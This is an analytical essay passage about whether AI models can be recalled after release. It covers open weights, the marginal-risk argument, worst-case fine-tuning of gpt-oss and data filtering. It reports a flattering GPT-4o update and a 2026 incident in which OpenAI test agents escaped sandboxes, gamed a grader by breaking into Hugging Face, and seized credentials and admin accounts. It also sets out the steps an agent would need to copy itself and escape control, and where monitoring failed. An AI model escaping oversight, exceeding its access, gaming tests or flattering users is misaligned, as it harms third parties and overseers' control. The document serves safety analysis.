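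If open models trail closed models by a constant number of months, they still reach the same level of danger, only later. Suppose a closed model becomes able in January to help an amateur break into hospital networks. Its provider can watch for that use, block it, or withdraw the model. With a four-month gap, an open model with the same ability appears in May, and nobody can withdraw it after its release. Hospitals that are warned in January have four months to prepare.

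If the gap shrinks to one month, they have until February. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch before the worm appeared, and that was not enough for many of them. A shorter gap also gives the developer of the open model less time to learn from how people misuse the closed one.

### The marginal-risk argument

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, and set out six steps for doing so. The analyst names a specific threat, works out how much of that harm occurs without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the harm, estimates how easily defenders could deal with the added harm, and states the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

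If fraudsters succeed 100 times a month with the tools they have, and an open model would raise this to 105, the marginal risk is five frauds a month. A critic who attributes all 105 to the model includes 100 that would have happened anyway, and a supporter who argues that fraud is nothing new ignores the five that the model would add.

The method does not always support release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low at the time, because other tools existed and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. The IWF's figures since are consistent with that judgement.

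They also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most skipped some of the steps. This was a fair criticism in 2024, when people in the debate often showed that a model would answer a harmful question but did not check whether a search engine would too.

The strongest objection is that this calculation can become outdated while the weights remain available. A developer compares its model with the alternatives that exist at the time of release. If someone fine-tunes the model a year later, or builds a program that makes it far more useful to criminals, the five extra frauds could become thirty. A developer that hosts its model can then reverse its decision, but one that has published the weights cannot. The attack frameworks that worry the British agency are programs of this kind, which let attackers do more with a model without changing its weights.

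A second problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If there are 100 frauds to begin with and ten releases add five each, the total rises to 150, even though each release passed the test.

Supporters of open release can answer that old models rarely matter for long. By the time anybody has improved one, better models are usually free to download, so a criminal would use those instead. The first LLaMA lost most of its importance this way when Llama 2 came out. Being unable to recall an old model then adds only the harm that the best model available later could not do, which may be none.

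That is a good answer for one developer acting alone, but it assumes others will keep publishing better models. If every developer relies on it, nobody is responsible for the combined risk. It also fails in the case people worry about most, in which a release proves dangerous and other developers respond by withholding their own models. The dangerous model then remains the best one available.

### What defenders of open models want to keep

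A decision about release involves benefits as well as marginal risk, and open models do a lot of good. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model along with its training data and code.

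Lower price is another benefit of open models. Mozilla estimated that the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla has a stake in the argument, but it also acknowledges that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included everything needed to count as open source in the strict sense. Most developers publish the weights but not the training data.

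Many of these users benefit because nobody can take the model back. The broadcaster does not have to worry that a company in California will raise its prices, change the model or close. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, which is often impossible with a hosted model.

Defenders against hacking benefit as well. In a forecast of threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected capable open models to make both attack and defence tools easier to build. It is unclear which side gains more, and the answer may change with each generation of models.

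### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

People who have a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so a developer who tests only the released model learns little about what others may turn it into. OpenAI tried to address this in 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. It had delayed the release that summer to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out.

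Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a capable attacker with a strong technical team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. Then they trained it to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It practised biology tasks with a web browser, and practised hacking on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

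The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. It did worse than o3 in both areas. They found that it might be slightly better at biology than other open models, but was not much of an advance on them. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025.

The second comparison is a marginal-risk test, and outside data support it. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a general score of 140.8. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2, and a Qwen model Alibaba published eleven days before gpt-oss scored 145.8. These scores do not measure skill in biology, but by this general measure at least two more capable open models were already available that August.

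This is a much better test than asking the released model a list of forbidden questions, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. Its weakness is that "worst case" means the worst one team could achieve with the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI's staff are probably better at this than most criminals, so the result may well have overestimated the risk at the time. But attackers have unlimited time and will have better training methods and tools. The tests were also substitutes for real attacks. Solving capture-the-flag puzzles doesn't show that a model can break into a company, and nobody can responsibly test whether a person could use the model to make a biological weapon.

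The comparison with o3 was also soon out of date. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.3. In January 2026, less than six months after gpt-oss, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index again measures general ability, but anyone could now download a model that scored about the same as the one OpenAI had used as its safe upper limit. OpenAI's tests are useful for deciding on a single release, and its decision was probably right, but they were never meant to show what other companies' models could do.

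### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

If people can train safeguards away, a developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on all the text and others on text from which a filter had removed documents that could help with biological weapons. The filter first flagged documents containing terms from a list. In some versions, a small language model then classified the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

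The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and no worse than unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after training.

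Those 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so the experiment shows that a fairly small attack fails, but not what a larger one would do. An attacker would also need a large collection of suitable text, and someone who has that text and can understand it may not need the model.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if the model could look it up with a search tool. Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for removing skills. The text that trains a model to find and fix software flaws also trains it to exploit them, so a developer could hardly remove one skill and keep the other.

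Filtering might also work less well on Amazon Ergo because of its size. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, 160 times as many as the models in the experiment, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. A follow-up from January 2026, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, gives some reason for optimism. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that the effect grew with the size of the model. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For this result to apply to Ergo, the trend would have to continue up to a model about 600 times larger.

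Filtering training data does not affect models that have already been released, and people may prefer the old ones. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, was trained on data with most explicit images removed. Many users complained about the results and kept using version 1.5, which they could do because they had the file. A filtered language model would face the same competition from unfiltered ones, including those of other companies, and an unfiltered rival that is four months behind can undo most of the benefit.

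OpenAI had also tried to keep gpt-oss from learning dangerous biology by filtering such material out of its training data. It then tried to restore that ability in tests, which complements the filtering well because it measures how much an attacker could recover.

### Rules on open weights

Criminal law can apply to copies of a model that its developer can't recall. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com. The bill that introduced the offence also covered possession, as the IWF explained in March 2026, when the bill was still before Parliament. Meta could not have made a stranger delete LLaMA, but a person who keeps one of these models risks prison just for having the file, if police find it.

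The IWF wrote at the same time that the US had no federal law explicitly banning these image generators and that the EU was still negotiating a ban. A US district court had also ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not making them.

These laws target models built for abuse. General models such as Stable Diffusion, which people can misuse but mostly don't, are a harder case, and governments have been reluctant to restrict them. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them yet, because it found the evidence of marginal risk insufficient. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

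The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both fall below that threshold, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-5, a closed model with nearly the same score as Kimi K2.5, took perhaps eleven times as much computing, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. A threshold based on computing can therefore miss capable open models, although the European Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

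Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The provider of an open model could comply by taking down its own page and asking hosting companies to remove theirs. Runway's experience with Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed that this makes the weights only a little harder to find.

China's government has the most direct influence over the best open models, because Chinese companies make most of them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A licence requirement could not recall the copies of Kimi that people in other countries already have.

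The draft offers simplified licensing for later open releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If officials apply this requirement to new open weights, they will have a chance to stop a model before its release, the only time they can do so. They might be motivated more by competition with the United States than by safety, although the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims.

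## Cases in which an operator could still withdraw the software

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. OpenAI replaced a model this way in April 2025, days after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Operators have since stopped a worm that spread through a software registry and stopped a group of AI agents that broke into another company. In each case, they ended the activity but could not undo all of its effects.

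### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they suggested, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it had even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

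OpenAI hosts the models behind ChatGPT, so it can switch all users to a different model at once without their having to install anything. Withdrawing a model also requires a good version to go back to, and OpenAI had kept the previous one.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started moving users back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by Sam Altman saying that all free users had the old version again and paying users would follow.

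The update was therefore fully in use for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, and OpenAI took no action for most of that time. OpenAI could also have stopped the update before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

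The trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI thought one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A trial that measures whether people like the model has the same bias, so a flattering model may well do better in it than an honest one.

Restoring the old model did not change the answers people had already read. If ChatGPT had encouraged someone to send an angry resignation letter on Saturday, the rollback on Monday came too late to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many had acted on bad advice. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so some users probably never learned that their advice that weekend came from a faulty version.

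### Shai-Hulud in the npm registry

npm is a public registry of packages, pieces of JavaScript code that developers reuse in their own programs. GitHub runs it. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of these packages. It took its name from the repositories it created to store stolen credentials, according to Cyber Daily's *GitHub to address npm supply chain* (2025).

eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Triggers GitHub’s Push for Stronger npm Security* (2025) describes how it spread through the accounts of package maintainers. A package can include a script that runs when somebody installs it. The worm's script searched the developer's computer for credentials, including npm tokens, which are long strings of characters that let a program publish packages in the developer's name. With a token, the worm could publish infected versions of that developer's own packages.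 Other developers then installed those, and the worm stole their tokens too.

If a developer who maintains 20 packages installs one infected package, the worm can infect all 20. If just two of the people who install those packages also publish packages, the worm can spread from two more accounts. It used install scripts and publishing tokens, which are ordinary features that many developers rely on, so npm had no flaw to patch like the one behind EternalBlue, which Microsoft patched.

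The worm depended on the npm registry, where GitHub could delete infected packages and refuse new ones without access to any developer's computer. GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. On 22 September it announced that it had removed more than 500 packages and was blocking uploads that contained known signs of the worm, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025). René-Corail, a GitHub employee, said that the worm could otherwise have led to an endless stream of attacks.

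Removing a package from npm prevents new downloads but doesn't delete the copies developers have already installed. The upload filter could recognise only signs that GitHub already knew.

The stolen credentials were harder to deal with. The worm published many of them in public repositories, where anyone could copy them before GitHub took the repositories down, and neither GitHub nor the owners could know who had. Owners therefore had to replace their credentials. A token works only while the service that issued it accepts it, so an owner who cancels the old token makes every copy useless without finding any of them. Model weights cannot be cancelled this way, because they run without anyone's approval.

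New Zealand's cybersecurity agency told developers to replace all their credentials immediately (NCSC New Zealand, 2025). Developers had no reliable way to tell which ones the worm had found, so replacing only those known to be stolen could have missed some. The agency and its US counterpart, CISA (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025), also told developers to require a second proof of identity at login that a phishing message can't steal. None of these steps could undo what an attacker had already done with a stolen credential, such as copying a company's private code.

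GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) promised stricter login rules and tokens with narrower permissions, but a second version of the worm appeared in November. It ran before a package had finished installing, and the security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 repositories where the worm had published stolen data.

The November version of the worm was also riskier to stop. GitLab found that it would try to delete the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. If GitHub had removed all the worm's repositories and cancelled all the stolen tokens at the same time, it might have triggered the deletion on thousands of computers.

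Microsoft later identified Mini Shai-Hulud, a smaller relative of the worm, in more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers. GitHub could end an outbreak on its registry but could not recall the worm's code from people who wanted to adapt it.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its unreleased models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks step by step) on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were in sandboxes and lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its public models. Some got out onto the Internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

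That count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which relied on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

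Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them began to exchange tips on an improvised message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer.

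Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier. (OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, had said that they were after the solutions.)

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a machine that one of Modal's customers rented.

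Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. It guessed somebody had either tricked a hosted model into attacking or used an open one. When it tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it learned of the break-in only a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

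OpenAI had received warnings before then. These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the Internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage that agents had caused, and began repairs that also erased the message board |
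| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the Internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then locked them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection |
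| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The people who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of the communication in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so the estimate may be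 too favourable.

#### How the agents stopped

Most of the attacking agents stopped before either company is known to have acted against them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

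Other agents kept working inside OpenAI's network until 19 July. Five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first steps to stop them. In that time they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store and created an administrator account. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to this alert, the agents would have stopped about two hours before they reached the secrets.

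Once OpenAI began to act, it was able to end the running tests within hours. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the 311 repositories the agents had used as a message board, and blocked anyone from restarting ExploitGym. By 23 July they had reported that every model in the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked away the weights. Six days later they found another version still available. An operator that wants to withdraw a model has to know where it keeps every copy.

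Stopping an agent also did not remove what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access.

#### What remained outside OpenAI

The agents had left programs running on Hugging Face's machines, taken over the rented machine at Modal and stored files in an account at a third company. None of these places is known to have held a copy of a model. The models ran on OpenAI's servers and sent instructions to the programs outside, much as a command server does. Hugging Face removed the programs on its machines, and OpenAI arranged to preserve the files at the third company and then take them down.

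OpenAI's timeline lists stolen credentials, source code and datasets, but no model weights. Nobody outside the company has fully checked this. OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to events up to 13 July and excluded the extent of the security breach. The investigation therefore did not cover the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

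Hugging Face's account of its own systems is more detailed. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators reconstructed them from Hugging Face's records and logs recovered from the machine at Modal. They found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and had not altered any public models.

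The companies could replace the stolen credentials, as npm's users had done, but they could not make the data private again. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and posted some private data in public datasets, part of it encrypted. Anyone who found it there could have kept a copy.

Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The main practical difference is that OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting down programs on its own computers, while Morris's worm ran on other people's computers and had no stop mechanism. The cases also differ legally, because the court that upheld Morris's conviction required proof that he meant to access the computers, and OpenAI says nobody there meant its agents to attack Hugging Face.

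Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

OpenAI could stop its agents because the weights they ran on stayed on its servers. To escape its operator's control, an agent would have to obtain a copy of its weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for those computers or break into them, and keep anyone from shutting the copy down.

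RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests these abilities separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 groups, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups.

This standard is easy to meet. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. RepliBench is therefore useful as an early warning, since an agent that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, but the benchmark doesn't show that the model could do any of these tasks reliably.

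The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights from a poorly protected server. They struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the five models was yet a credible threat, but that models were improving quickly.

By December 2025 the institute had reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-copying tests. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to work in real conditions. The tests used simplified environments, and succeeding at separate steps is easier than completing all of them in a row. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

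But a 13% chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if many agents try. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Real attempts are not independent. All 20 fail if the weights sit behind a protection that the model cannot get past, but if agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, one agent's discovery can help the other 19.

The events of July 2026 provide newer evidence about some of these abilities, from real systems. Without being asked, the agents took control of a rented machine outside OpenAI, found working credentials and storage, and became administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI's first statement also cited tests by the UK institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had improved at long, multi-step hacking operations. The 2025 results therefore probably understate what current models can do.

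The agents were trying to pass their exercises, however, so the break-in did not test whether they could copy themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any attempt to take the weights. A large model also needs far more computing power than the small programs the agents left on other companies' machines, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents had obtained enough to run one.

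Whether an operator can withdraw an agent also depends on what the agent copies. An agent consists of a model and a much smaller program that gives the model its tasks and tools. The small program is fairly easy to copy to another computer, but if the copy still sends its requests to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can cut it off by closing the account it uses. Only a copy that includes the model's weights can keep working without OpenAI. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the research model's weights and restricted access to them, which makes them harder to copy.

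An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights instead of stealing them. It would still need suitable hardware and a way to keep anyone from switching it off.
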